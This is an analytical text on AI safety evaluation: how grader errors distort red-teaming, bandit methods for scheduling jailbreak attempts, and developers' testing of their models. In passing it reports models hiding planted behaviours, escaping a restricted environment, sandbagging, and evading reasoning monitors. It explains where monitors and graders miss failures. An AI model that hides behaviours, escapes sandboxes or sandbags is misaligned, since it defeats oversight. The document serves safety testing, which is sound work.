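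How a behaviour is planted can also affect how easily it is found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to misbehave, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not admit to when asked. An AI investigator then looked for the behaviours. It succeeded more often when the models had learned them from synthetic documents than when they had learned them from example conversations. Training the models further not to confess made the behaviours even harder to find. These results concern investigators rather than graders, but they suggest that success on one kind of planted misbehaviour may not carry over to another.

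Planted responses can also contain accidental clues. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026), a length limit cut off the false answers in every Turkish item from one of the two models that wrote them. As a result, the experiment appeared to show a grader bias that didn't exist, and the standard robustness checks made it look more convincing. Comparing the lengths and endings of planted and ordinary responses takes minutes and would catch an error like this.

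If planted failures are easier to spot than real ones, testers will overestimate the grader's sensitivity, and using that estimate to correct a measured failure rate will make the model look too safe. Suppose a model really fails 15% of the time, and the grader wrongly flags 5% of good responses but catches only 30% of real failures. The measured failure rate is 8.75%. If the grader caught 90% of the planted failures, the correction would give 4.4%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected rate.

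Planted failures are therefore more useful for rejecting a grader than for approving one. A grader that misses obvious planted failures in a category shouldn't score that category, and a tester can find this out in an afternoon. If the grader catches them, the tester should try harder ones, preferably real failures that people have confirmed in earlier red-teaming of the same category. Some of these should come from responses the grader passed, because using only failures it first flagged would make it look more accurate than it is.

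## Experiments on where to spend red-teaming attempts and human labels

A tester can use Neyman allocation to divide her attempts when she wants to estimate a failure rate. If she wants to find failures, she can instead decide after each result where to aim the next attempt. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, most of which use an automated grader to judge whether an attempt succeeded, so the grader's errors affect where later attempts go.

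### The allocation problem

Testers have more attacks than they can run. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turned published jailbreaks into 30 ready-to-run programs and tried them on ten models, with GPT-4o as the grader. On GPT-5.1, the average measured success rate was 29.5%, but six attacks never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. That attack never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B, where the average was 9% but a different attack succeeded 82% of the time.

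Running all 30 attacks on 100 requests takes 3,000 attempts, and the tester has to repeat them whenever the model or its defences change. If she can make only five attempts per request, she has to guess from past results which attacks will work. Each attempt she uses on the attack that looks best leaves one fewer for finding out whether another is better. Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines.

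*Thompson sampling* is a common solution. It keeps a success count and a failure count for each option, both starting at 1, and repeats these steps:

1. For each option, draw a random success rate from the range that its counts make plausible (formally, from a beta distribution with those two counts).
2. Try the option with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that option's success count or failure count, depending on the result.

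Suppose the grader has flagged 3 of 10 responses about fraud and 1 of 10 about harassment. The counts are 4 and 8 for fraud, so its draws average 4/12, or 33%. They are 2 and 10 for harassment, so its draws average 17%. With so few attempts, the draws vary widely, and harassment gets the higher draw, and therefore the next attempt, 16% of the time. When it does, its chance of getting the following attempt rises to 28% if the grader flags the response and falls to 13% if the grader passes it.

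An option with a poor record therefore still gets an occasional try, but less often as evidence against it accumulates.

### Thirty attacks, five attempts

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used Fang and colleagues' 30 attacks to compare four ways of choosing. The researchers first measured each attack's success rate on 50 harmful requests. They then tested the methods on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, which didn't overlap with the first 50. For each request, they ran up to five attacks and stopped at the first success. The four methods were:

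- trying the attacks in order of past success
- Thompson sampling, starting from the past success rates and updating the counts after each request
- having GPT-4o rank the attacks for each request, based on their past success and on descriptions of the attacks and the model
- adjusting GPT-4o's ranking for each attack's successes and failures on earlier requests.

The table shows the share of requests for which each method found a success on GPT-5.2.

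| Added defence | Past success | Thompson sampling | GPT-4o ranking | GPT-4o ranking with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 77.6% | 79% | 79.8% |
| Inferring the real request from the response | 62% | 62.2% | 67% | 67% |
| Testing slightly altered copies of the prompt | 51% | 54.8% | 54% | 55% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 19% | 25.4% | 28% | 34.6% |

Without an added defence, the best and worst methods differed by fewer than three requests. The choice of method mattered most with Llama Guard, because the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten and the one previously ranked seventh became the most successful. With 100 requests, the rise from 19% to 34.6% is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it comes from one model and one classifier.

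Past results were still very useful. On GPT-5.2 with no added defence, trying attacks in order of past success found one that worked for 77% of requests. Without past results, a random order found one for 19%. Thompson sampling, which learned from scratch, reached 64%, slightly more than the 61% for GPT-4o's ranking with feedback. But exploring wasted attempts where the past ranking was already good. On Google's Gemma 4 26B, the first attack succeeded on 59% of requests with the past ranking and on 49.8% with Thompson sampling.

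The two methods that use feedback respond to it at very different speeds. In Thompson sampling, an attack's whole past record counts as only five attempts, so an attack with a past success rate of 80% starts with counts of 5 and 2. Ten failures in a row would lower its average draw from 71% to 29%. The adjusted GPT-4o ranking uses this score:

score = 31 − position in GPT-4o's ranking + ln((1 + successes) / (1 + failures))

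Twenty failures in a row lower an attack's score by only about 3, equivalent to three places in the ranking. An attack that GPT-4o always ranked 20th would not be tried within 100 requests. Because scores change so slowly, request order probably had less effect on this method, changing its results by no more than two percentage points, compared with two to eight for Thompson sampling.

GPT-4o's rankings also use extra tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without an added defence, ranking with feedback used about 18,000 tokens per successful request, compared with 4,600 for the past ranking. With Llama Guard, ranking with feedback used slightly fewer tokens than the past ranking, about 65,000 compared with 70,000, because the past ranking wasted so many attempts. These totals count all tokens equally, although providers usually charge less for cached text, which made up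 about 90% of what GPT-4o read for the rankings.

### Who decided what counted as a success?

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* does not name the grader that decided whether an attack had succeeded. Fang and colleagues used GPT-4o in their standard tests, so it may have been the grader here too. If so, the same model ranked the attacks and judged the results, and an attack whose successes GPT-4o failed to recognise could have been ranked too low and then scored too low.

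Fang and colleagues checked their programs against the published attacks. The programs reproduced the published success rates fairly well on average, with a mean difference of 0.26 percentage points, but the rates for individual attacks were up to 16 points lower or 20 points higher. However, the published rates also came mostly from automated graders.

The results with Llama Guard are the most sensitive to grader errors. If every response were harmless and the grader wrongly flagged 4% of them, five attempts per request would produce at least one false success for 18% of requests, almost the 19% that the past ranking achieved. The real effect is probably smaller, because Llama Guard blocks many responses and graders rarely mistake a blocked response for a harmful one. The grader is also likely to miss harmful responses more often here. Llama Guard is itself a safety classifier and has already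 missed any harmful response that gets past it, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that graders tend to fail on the same responses.

Feedback can also move an attack up the ranking because it often causes false alarms. Each false alarm ends the search on that request before the method tries an attack that really works. Some of the gain from 28% to 34.6% could therefore come from false alarms. People could find out how much by reading the flagged responses from both methods.

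However, every request in this set-up gets up to five attempts, so the search can't neglect a whole category of harm. Requests on which the grader misses a success get more attempts than others, because the search continues after the miss. The search can still neglect a type of attack whose successes the grader fails to recognise.

### Learning from a safety classifier

Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) report this kind of error in *Red-Bandit*. Their system chooses among ten styles of attack, using Llama Guard's verdict on each response as the reward. They rejected GPT-4o as the grader for their published results because it often missed successful attacks when the response was written in an inoffensive style. If GPT-4o had supplied the rewards, the system would have learned to avoid the attack styles that led to such responses.

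They tested two ways of choosing a style. A mostly greedy method picks the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random style otherwise. *Upper confidence bound* (UCB) adds a bonus for uncertainty to each style's record and picks the style with the highest total, so styles with few attempts get more chances. On Llama 3.1 8B, the mostly greedy method used a single style for 76% of its attempts, and six of the ten styles got 1.3% or less each. With UCB, each style got between 5% and 17% of the attempts.

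On three of the four models for which Ziakas and colleagues report how often each style was used, the greedy method and UCB used different styles most often. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the greedy method used one style for 71% of its attempts, while UCB used that style for 10% and another more often. They suggest that the most-used styles reveal a model's weaknesses, but the greedy method may have settled on whichever style worked early on, so a tester shouldn't treat its choices as a ranking of weaknesses.

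Learning which style to use also helped less than the overall results suggest. Against Llama 3.1 8B, attack models trained for each style succeeded on the first attempt for 55.8% of the 104 test requests when the style was chosen at random and 58.7% when the choice was learned, a difference of three requests.

In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a neural-network version of Thompson sampling to choose from trillions of possible instructions for an attacking model. The reward was again a Llama Guard verdict. They compared random choice with two versions of their method, one set to explore widely and the other to exploit what had worked. The table shows the results of 10,000 attempts on Llama 3 70B.

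| Method | Flagged responses | Different source requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 876 | 864 | 0.26 |
| Mostly exploring | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.27 |
| Mostly exploiting | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.35 |

The exploiting version produced five times as many flags as random choice, but from only 22% more source requests. The exploring version produced about a third as many flags as the exploiting one but covered more source requests. A tester who wants to find different kinds of failure would probably do better with the exploring version, even though its attack success rate is far lower.

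Neither Ziakas and colleagues nor Zymet and colleagues estimated how Llama Guard's errors varied between styles or topics, though Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that it may have produced false positives and negatives. Both teams used a different grader for some of their final results. This reduces the risk of reporting false alarms that the system had learned to produce, but it doesn't help with successful attacks that Llama Guard misses. If Llama Guard misses the successful attacks in one style, the system stops using that style, and the second grader gets few of the resulting responses to judge.

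*ASTRA* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for testing AI coding assistants that makes some use of disagreements between automated checkers. Before using its limited queries, the system maps possible requests by features such as the type of bug and the kind of program, and looks for cases on which language models and code-scanning tools disagree. It then updates the probability that each case is unsafe for the assistant under test and applies what it learns to similar cases. Xu and colleagues report that the system found 11% to 66% more problems than existing methods.

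Starting with disputed cases is sensible, but the probabilities describe how likely the assistant is to fail, not how likely the checkers are to be wrong. Applying each result to similar cases also spreads errors, because one missed failure lowers the estimated risk for the whole group.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Bandit methods need some successful attempts to learn from. When a severe failure is so rare that no attempt has produced one, past counts don't show which option is most likely to do so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probability that a prompt will produce a failure, which can be above zero even if the prompt has never produced one.

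For each prompt in a small sample, they estimate the probability p that it draws the unwanted behaviour and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). In many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

ln(share of prompts above a given score) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts. Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor.

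Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a failure probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The forecast assumes that it keeps shrinking by a quarter:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | about 1 in 32,000 |
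| 100,000 | 3.4 | about 1 in 2,400 |

Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled prompts.

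In the budget test, a red-teamer had to choose between two models for writing prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better prompts, but the same budget bought 10 to 100 times as many from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 63% of 223 settings, the forecast, based on 100 to 1,000 prompts from each model, correctly identified which one would produce the riskiest prompt. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' best results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

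That advantage is modest, and it is less certain than it would be with 223 independent settings, because many of the settings reused the same prompts. But choosing the wrong model does little harm when the two are close. A tester could use the same method to compare categories in which she has seen no failures, though Jones and colleagues didn't test this.

The researchers did not use an LLM grader. In most tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer from the model's output probabilities, which missed answers that gave the same information in other words. In a smaller test, they drew 100 or more responses per prompt and searched them for a keyword.

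If a tester used a grader's verdicts instead, false alarms could hide the pattern. When the grader wrongly flags 1% of good responses, a prompt that fails once in a million attempts and one that fails once in 10,000 both appear to fail about 1% of the time. Missed failures distort this kind of forecast less. A grader that catches only 15% of failures on every prompt lowers each estimated probability by a factor of about seven, which is within the forecast's usual error.

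The forecast also assumes that future prompts resemble those in the sample. Attackers or red-teaming systems that adapt to the model's responses would break that assumption.

### How a scheduler abandons a category

Missed failures do much more damage when a bandit method divides attempts between categories. The model fails 20% of the time in both of the hypothetical categories B and C from earlier, but the grader catches 90% of failures in B and only 15% in C. Including false alarms, the grader flags 22% of responses in B and 7% in C.

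Suppose the tester makes 100 attempts in each category, gets 22 flags in B and 7 in C, and then uses Thompson sampling to divide another 800 attempts. The chance that the next attempt goes to C is 0.13%, and it shrinks further as evidence from B accumulates. Thompson sampling therefore almost stops testing C, although the model fails just as often there as in B.

Exploring more wouldn't correct this. Thompson sampling and UCB give uncertain options extra attempts in case their poor records are due to chance, but C's record isn't. After 10,000 attempts in C, the grader would still flag about 7% of them, and the scheduler would favor B with even higher statistical confidence.

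False alarms are easier to discover than missed failures. If the model never failed in some category but the grader flagged 30% of the responses there, the scheduler would send most attempts to that category, and anyone who read a few of the flagged responses would notice the problem. When the grader misses failures, the scheduler sends attempts elsewhere, so people see fewer responses from the category where the grader is wrong.

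One safeguard is to reserve a minimum share of attempts for each category. If C gets 20% of the 800 attempts, the model will produce about 32 failures there. But the grader will flag only about five of them, along with six harmless responses, so the tester also needs people to read a random sample of responses.

| Rule for the 800 attempts | Attempts in C | Responses from C that people read | Failures they find | Estimated failure rate in C |
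|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling alone | about 1 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| 20% reserved, people read all flags | 160 | 11 | 5 | 3% |
| 20% reserved, people read all flags and 50 random responses | 160 | 58 | 13 | 20% |

The estimates in the last column come from the grader's flags, the confirmed flags and the random responses, respectively. If people check only the flagged responses, C looks even safer than before, because they remove the false alarms but don't find the missed failures. With 10 failures in 50 random responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%, which excludes the grader's 7%. If the tester then gives the scheduler the results of random human checks from both categories instead of the grader's verdicts, the scheduler will divide the attempts about equally.

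If C really were safe, reserving 160 of B's attempts for it would mean about 29 fewer confirmed failures, though many of the missed failures would probably be repeats of ones the tester had already seen.

A quicker check is to read, from each category, 20 random responses that the grader passed. In category C, the tester would expect to find three or four bad ones and would have a 98% chance of finding at least one. She can run this check before turning on the scheduler and again whenever the model, attacks or grader change.

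Correcting the verdicts mathematically is less practical. In C, where J is 0.10, each flag would have to count as 9.5 failures and each pass as −0.5 to give the right average, so a few chance flags would make the scheduler quickly return to C.

### Choosing responses for people to label

Once the first checks show where the grader is weak, the tester can use more of her labels there. She has to keep track of how likely she was to choose each response, or the results will be biased. Suppose she has 1,000 responses from each category and labels one in ten of the responses the grader passed in C, but only one in 40 in B. Each missed failure she finds in C then stands for ten, and each one in B stands for 40. In C, she would label 93 passed responses and find about 17 bad ones, which gives an estimate of 170 missed failures.

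The grader's scores may be a poor guide to which responses to label. Landesberg found this when he favoured prompts whose top scores were close. The tester should therefore choose at least some responses at random.

Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, address the next step, which is how to get the most from a small set of human labels. Their method, *tensor factorisation*, assumes that a few hidden factors explain how every rater, human or automated, judges every model on every prompt. For each rater, the value of a model's response is:

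value = sum over factors of (model's strength × prompt's demand × rater's weight)

Cut-off points then convert the value to a rating, as in item response theory.

Suppose there are two factors, how clearly a chatbot refuses and how well it withholds dangerous details. Chatbot X has a strength of 0.9 on refusing and 0.2 on withholding, and chatbot Y has 0.6 and 0.8. A fraud prompt requires both equally. A grader that gives the factors weights of 1 and 0.1 prefers X, by 0.92 to 0.68. People who give them weights of 1 and 2 prefer Y, by 2.2 to 1.3.

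The method first estimates the strengths, the demands and the graders' weights from many automated grades. It then holds the strengths and demands fixed and uses the human labels only to estimate the human weights and cut-offs. This takes far fewer labels than estimating everything from human ratings.

Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to modelling how a grader's error varies by category, because a grader with the wrong weights makes larger errors on prompts where the factors it underweights matter. Maia Polo and colleagues report that with human labels for as little as 10% of the data, they could recover the models' ranking in each category and find significant differences between models on individual prompts. But they tested the method on image generation and general chatbot quality, not on safety.

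The automated grades may also lack information that a safety tester needs, a problem these tests may not have shown. If every grader gave the second factor a weight of zero, the grades would contain no information about which chatbot withholds dangerous details, and estimating the human weights afterwards couldn't recover it. An optional third step adjusts the strengths and demands to fit the human labels too, but it works best with at least a few labels per prompt and invalidates the method's usual confidence intervals.

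A tester can look for such a blind spot by setting aside some randomly chosen human labels from each category and comparing them with the method's predictions. If the predictions are good in most categories but poor in one, she should rely only on human labels in that category.

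## How evaluation programmes divide their red-teaming effort

A formula for allocating red-teaming effort needs categories, failure rates and grader error rates. A developer with a new kind of model has little of this information, so its staff have to start from judgement. They use automated grades later to help decide which tests to keep and which results to investigate.

### Choosing areas before testing starts

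*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company plans tests by outside experts. Staff begin with *threat modelling*, a structured attempt to work out who could misuse the model and what harm they could do. They consider where they expect the model to be more capable, where earlier models caused policy problems, and how people will probably use the new system. Internal teams usually set the initial priorities because they see the early results first. The outside experts then narrow or widen these priorities.

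Red-teaming priorities differ between products. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and autonomous or power-seeking behaviour. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, OpenAI gave more weight to misinformation and biased depictions of people. Failure counts from a text model would have been a poor guide to setting priorities for DALL-E 3.

Ahmad and colleagues don't report how many hours or prompts each area received. They do say that the choice between human and automated testing depends on how mature the existing evaluations are and how much confidence staff have in them. Under this rule, people test the areas where the automated measurements are least trustworthy. This is close to dividing effort by grader accuracy, but "confidence" here is an opinion rather than a measured J. A tester could replace that opinion with a measurement by labelling a small random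 sample in each area.

Severity also affects the order of testing. In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, OpenAI prioritises biological evaluations over chemical ones because a biological attack could do more harm. It uses the biological results as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category. This saves effort, but a model that improved at chemistry and not at biology could become dangerous without the biological results showing it.

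Effort also grows as a model approaches a capability threshold, whether or not anyone has seen the model cause harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate biological evaluations for the company's "High" and "Critical" capability thresholds. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it has begun to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology and is developing four representative scenarios for more detailed analysis.

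### From human findings to automated tests

Human red-teaming is expensive, so OpenAI reuses the findings. Ahmad and colleagues ask each red-teamer to record the prompt and response, the category, a risk level and the reasons for it. Staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and whether the response violates it. If no policy applies, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do before a grader can have a rubric.

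OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 this way. Open-ended red-teaming exposed gaps in three areas: images likely to misinform, jailbreaks that produced sexually explicit images, and self-harm. OpenAI chose narrower topics within these areas, used the red-teamers' prompts as seeds, and had GPT-4 write similar ones. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused each bad prompt or rewritten it sufficiently.

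GPT-4 both wrote the prompts and graded the results. If it had a poor grasp of some kind of explicit request, it might have written few examples of it and also failed to recognise it in responses. Both errors would lower the measured failure rate for reasons unrelated to safety. Comparing the grader's results on GPT-4's prompts with its results on a held-out set of the original human prompts would expose part of this problem.

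Open-ended testing can also find failures that belong to no existing category, which a scheduler that only divides attempts between existing categories cannot target. Red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built mitigations and an automated test that detects departures from the approved voice.

One interface Ahmad and colleagues describe shows red-teamers several responses to the same prompt side by side. Red-teamers can immediately see whether the responses differ in a way that matters, which helps them interpret a narrow spread of grader scores. Ahmad and colleagues present the interface as a way to make testing easier and don't connect it with checking graders.

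### Following earlier failures

Once a model passes nearly every prompt in a test, developers move on to harder prompts. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes. To keep measuring progress, it introduced Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that represent difficult examples from real use and are built around cases in which its existing models had not yet given ideal responses.

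This puts the effort where models have failed before, so OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. But the method depends on a person or a grader having noticed those failures. If a grader selected the conversations, the new benchmark would also leave out the failures the grader missed.

OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.2 used a filter that raises the same concern. The company adapted the StrongREJECT collection by inserting known jailbreaks into prompts from its disallowed-content tests. It then removed every example on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This is a crude way of focusing tests on prompts where results vary.

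Such a filter can remove more prompts from one category than another purely because the grader is worse there. In both of the hypothetical categories B and C from earlier, the model fails 20% of the time, but the grader flags 22% of responses in B and 7% in C. Suppose four similar models each give one response to every prompt, their results are independent, and the tester drops any prompt with no flags. She would keep 1 − 0.78^4, or 63%, of the prompts in B, but only 1 − 0.93^4, or 25%, in C. If B and C started with the same number of prompts, C would now have less than half as many as B. She could check whether the grader had caused such a gap by having people read some responses to the discarded prompts.

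OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. The prompts were written by attacking models that had been told to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so OpenAI could check whether Astra's resistance extended beyond the attacks it had trained on. OpenAI reports the refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals.

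Astra refused more often than its predecessors, but some of that lead comes from how the prompts were chosen. If two models each failed on a random 10% of prompts, and a tester kept only the prompts the first model failed on, the first would fail on all of them and the second on 10%. OpenAI acknowledges that lower scores for the older models are expected. The test can still show whether old weaknesses are gone, but not how much safer Astra is overall.

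A second test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks, and plots the success rate against n. The plot addresses the objection that an attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. Because a single response graded unsafe counts as a failure, false alarms affect the result more as n grows.

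OpenAI has retired two older tests of *prompt injection* because recent models nearly always passed them. In this kind of attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to redirect an AI agent. On the newer test, the measured failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

With such a low measured rate, false alarms can't exceed 0.21% of all responses, but any number of successful attacks could have been missed. If the judging method caught only half of the successful attacks on each model and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be 7.5% and 0.42%. The improvement would still be 18-fold because the method would have missed the same share for both models.

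### What the numbers reveal about effort

Developers and institutes publish the size of some tests, but in units that are hard to compare.

| Tester and model | Test | Amount of testing | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions | Share of correct answers |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Stereotyping by user's name | More than 600 prompts | Differences rated by GPT-4o |
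| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Simulated internal coding work | More than 54,000 tasks | Flags for serious misaligned behaviour |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Escapes from a restricted environment | More than 1,800 scenarios | Use of credentials or files outside it |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Biological-risk exercise | 16 participants in each of two scenarios | Graders' ratings of reports |
| UK AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra | Break-in to a simulated company network | 12 attempts | Whether the model broke in |

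The AI Security Institute's 12 attempts may have taken more effort than many tests with thousands of prompts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building the test network. A typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168 in tokens, so 12 would cost roughly $2,000. Building the test accounted for nearly all the expense.

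The model broke in on all 12 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is 78%, the rate at which 12 successes in a row would have a 5% chance. More attempts would add little. Unlike the institute's earlier tests, this one had no planted route for an attacker, so success didn't depend on finding a weakness the designers had in mind. The institute described the results as a minimum, because the model may be capable of more than the test showed.

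The biological-risk exercise took many staff hours. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account, in which most participants said they couldn't have done the task within 16 hours without the model. If all 16 participants in a scenario worked for 16 hours, they spent 256 hours on it. RAND's research assistants needed five minutes per response, and at that rate people could label about 3,000 ordinary answers in the same time.

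This gave Anthropic information that labels on ordinary answers couldn't have provided. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders noticed that the model tended to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work. An automated grader with the same tendency might have rated those variations too highly. Spending expert time here makes sense because the harm could be severe and because a language model may be least able to judge these answers.

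In the escape test, Anthropic deliberately weakened the restrictions, and most scenarios could be solved only by getting around them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. With 1,800 scenarios, the difference between the first two has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so it could easily be chance. The drop from 21% is far too large to be chance. Because the scenarios encouraged escape, these figures don't estimate how often the models would escape in normal use.

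OpenAI calculates the confidence intervals around its capability scores by resampling the attempts on each problem, which captures variation between attempts but not all of the variation between problems. It warns that the intervals can be too narrow when there are few attempts and the pass rate is near 0% or 100%. The same would apply to a safety category in which nearly every response passes.

*AILuminate* (2025), version 1.0 of a benchmark from the industry body MLCommons, uses defined hazard categories, a fixed set of prompts and an evaluator that combines several models. The developers assembled a dataset to fine-tune the evaluator. A fixed set of prompts lets buyers compare products, but testers can't redirect their effort in response to what they discover about one of them. Combining evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes, as those in the panels tested by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant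 did.

### Changes within a category

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) summarises safety changes by category. The model gave slightly fewer harmless responses than Claude Opus 5 in single-turn tests, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

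These are natural places to send more red-teamers, but the size of a measured change depends on the grader. A measured difference is the true difference multiplied by J, so a two-point rise in the measured failure rate would mean a true rise of about 2.4 points if J is 0.85 and 20 points if J is 0.10. A developer who investigated the largest measured declines first could leave the largest true decline until last. Readers could check the order if J were published beside the measured change for each category.

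Block counts from filters on live products are ambiguous in the same way. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the extra requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were false alarms. But a filter that had begun to miss harmful requests would also block fewer, so separate tests with requests known to be harmful are needed to tell which explanation is right.

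### How developers check their graders

A developer can also use the grader to choose which responses people read. Anthropic did this when it looked for *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance, in dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the procedure. Anthropic drew 1,000 random transcripts from four versions of the model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each one for sandbagging and for anything unusual or concerning. A researcher reviewed any transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10.

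The low thresholds are sensible because they reduce the risk of missing a real case that received a low but nonzero score, although researchers spend some time reading false alarms. They don't help when the grader gives a real case a score of zero. Suppose 900 transcripts fell below both thresholds and a researcher read 50 of them at random without finding any sandbagging. The 95% upper bound on the share missed would be about 6%, or 54 transcripts.

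For its test of whether responses stereotype users by name, OpenAI says earlier work showed that GPT-4o's ratings were consistent with human ratings. It doesn't report sensitivity or specificity there or alongside its scores for disallowed-content categories. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. It therefore publishes new scores for selected older models next to Astra's.

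This removes one source of error, since the same version of the grader now judges both models. The comparison can still be unfair, because a grader can be more accurate on one model's responses than on another's, as Mistral Large was on the biology answers.

OpenAI does publish error rates for a different kind of grader, a *monitor* that reads the reasoning its models write before they answer and looks for misbehaviour. In April 2026, the company added an evaluation of this monitor, here GPT-5 Thinking, to the GPT-5.2 card. The evaluation covers 24 test environments and uses a score that depends on both sensitivity and specificity. Charts break the score down by group of environments and show which of the two changed where the results got worse.

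A tester would need this kind of disclosure for each harm category. From the average alone, she would have learned only that GPT-5.2's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5's. The breakdown shows that most of the trouble was in two groups, Memory and Sandbagging, and that the monitor flagged too much in one and too little in the other. OpenAI's staff could use this to choose which transcripts to read.

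### When people reread the failures

Three results for GPT-5.2 changed in meaning when staff looked at the responses behind them.

The clearest case is a test in which the model receives an image and text that together ask for disallowed content about self-harm. OpenAI's grader reported failures, but staff who read them found false positives, acceptable responses that the grader had flagged. Based on that reading, OpenAI concluded that the model met its launch requirements, and it promised to deal with the grader's problems in a future version. It published the grader's score unchanged and doesn't say how many failures staff read or how many were false positives.

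Reading the flagged responses was a good way to avoid delaying a launch over a grader error. But, as in category C, checking only the flagged responses removes false alarms without finding missed failures, so it can only make a model look safer. For a launch decision about self-harm, staff should also read a sample of the responses that the grader passed.

On the jailbreak test, GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of the model, scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader. The rest appeared to reflect a real decline in some cases involving illicit activity, which the company said it would look into for future updates. Rereading gave staff one category to work on, when they could otherwise have blamed the grader for every error or searched for a weakness across all categories.

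The monitoring evaluation is the most detailed example. In the Memory tests, researchers planted a hint and measured whether it influenced the model's answer. The monitor's specificity appeared to fall sharply because it flagged many runs whose reference label was "unaffected". Another grader had assigned those labels based only on the final answer.

When staff read the supposed false alarms, they found that the model's reasoning often mentioned the hint and seemed to use it. The effect on the answer was subtle, so the answer grader had not detected it. OpenAI concluded that a substantial part of the measured decline might come from this mismatch, though it couldn't rule out that the model sometimes exaggerated its use of the hint.

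Faulty reference labels can greatly distort a monitor's measured specificity. Suppose the labels mark 100 runs as unaffected and the monitor flags 30 of them, giving a specificity of 0.70. If people decide that 20 of those 30 runs were in fact affected, 80 unaffected runs remain, of which the monitor flagged ten. Its specificity rises to 0.875, although its verdicts are the same.

In the Sandbagging tests, sensitivity had fallen. Staff read the missed cases and judged them to be genuine misses. In one pattern, the model wrote that it shouldn't use a hint but was still more likely to choose a wrong answer. The staff's reading thus weakened one alarming result and confirmed another from the same evaluation. This was possible because OpenAI already had separate figures for the two kinds of error and examined the one that had changed in each group.

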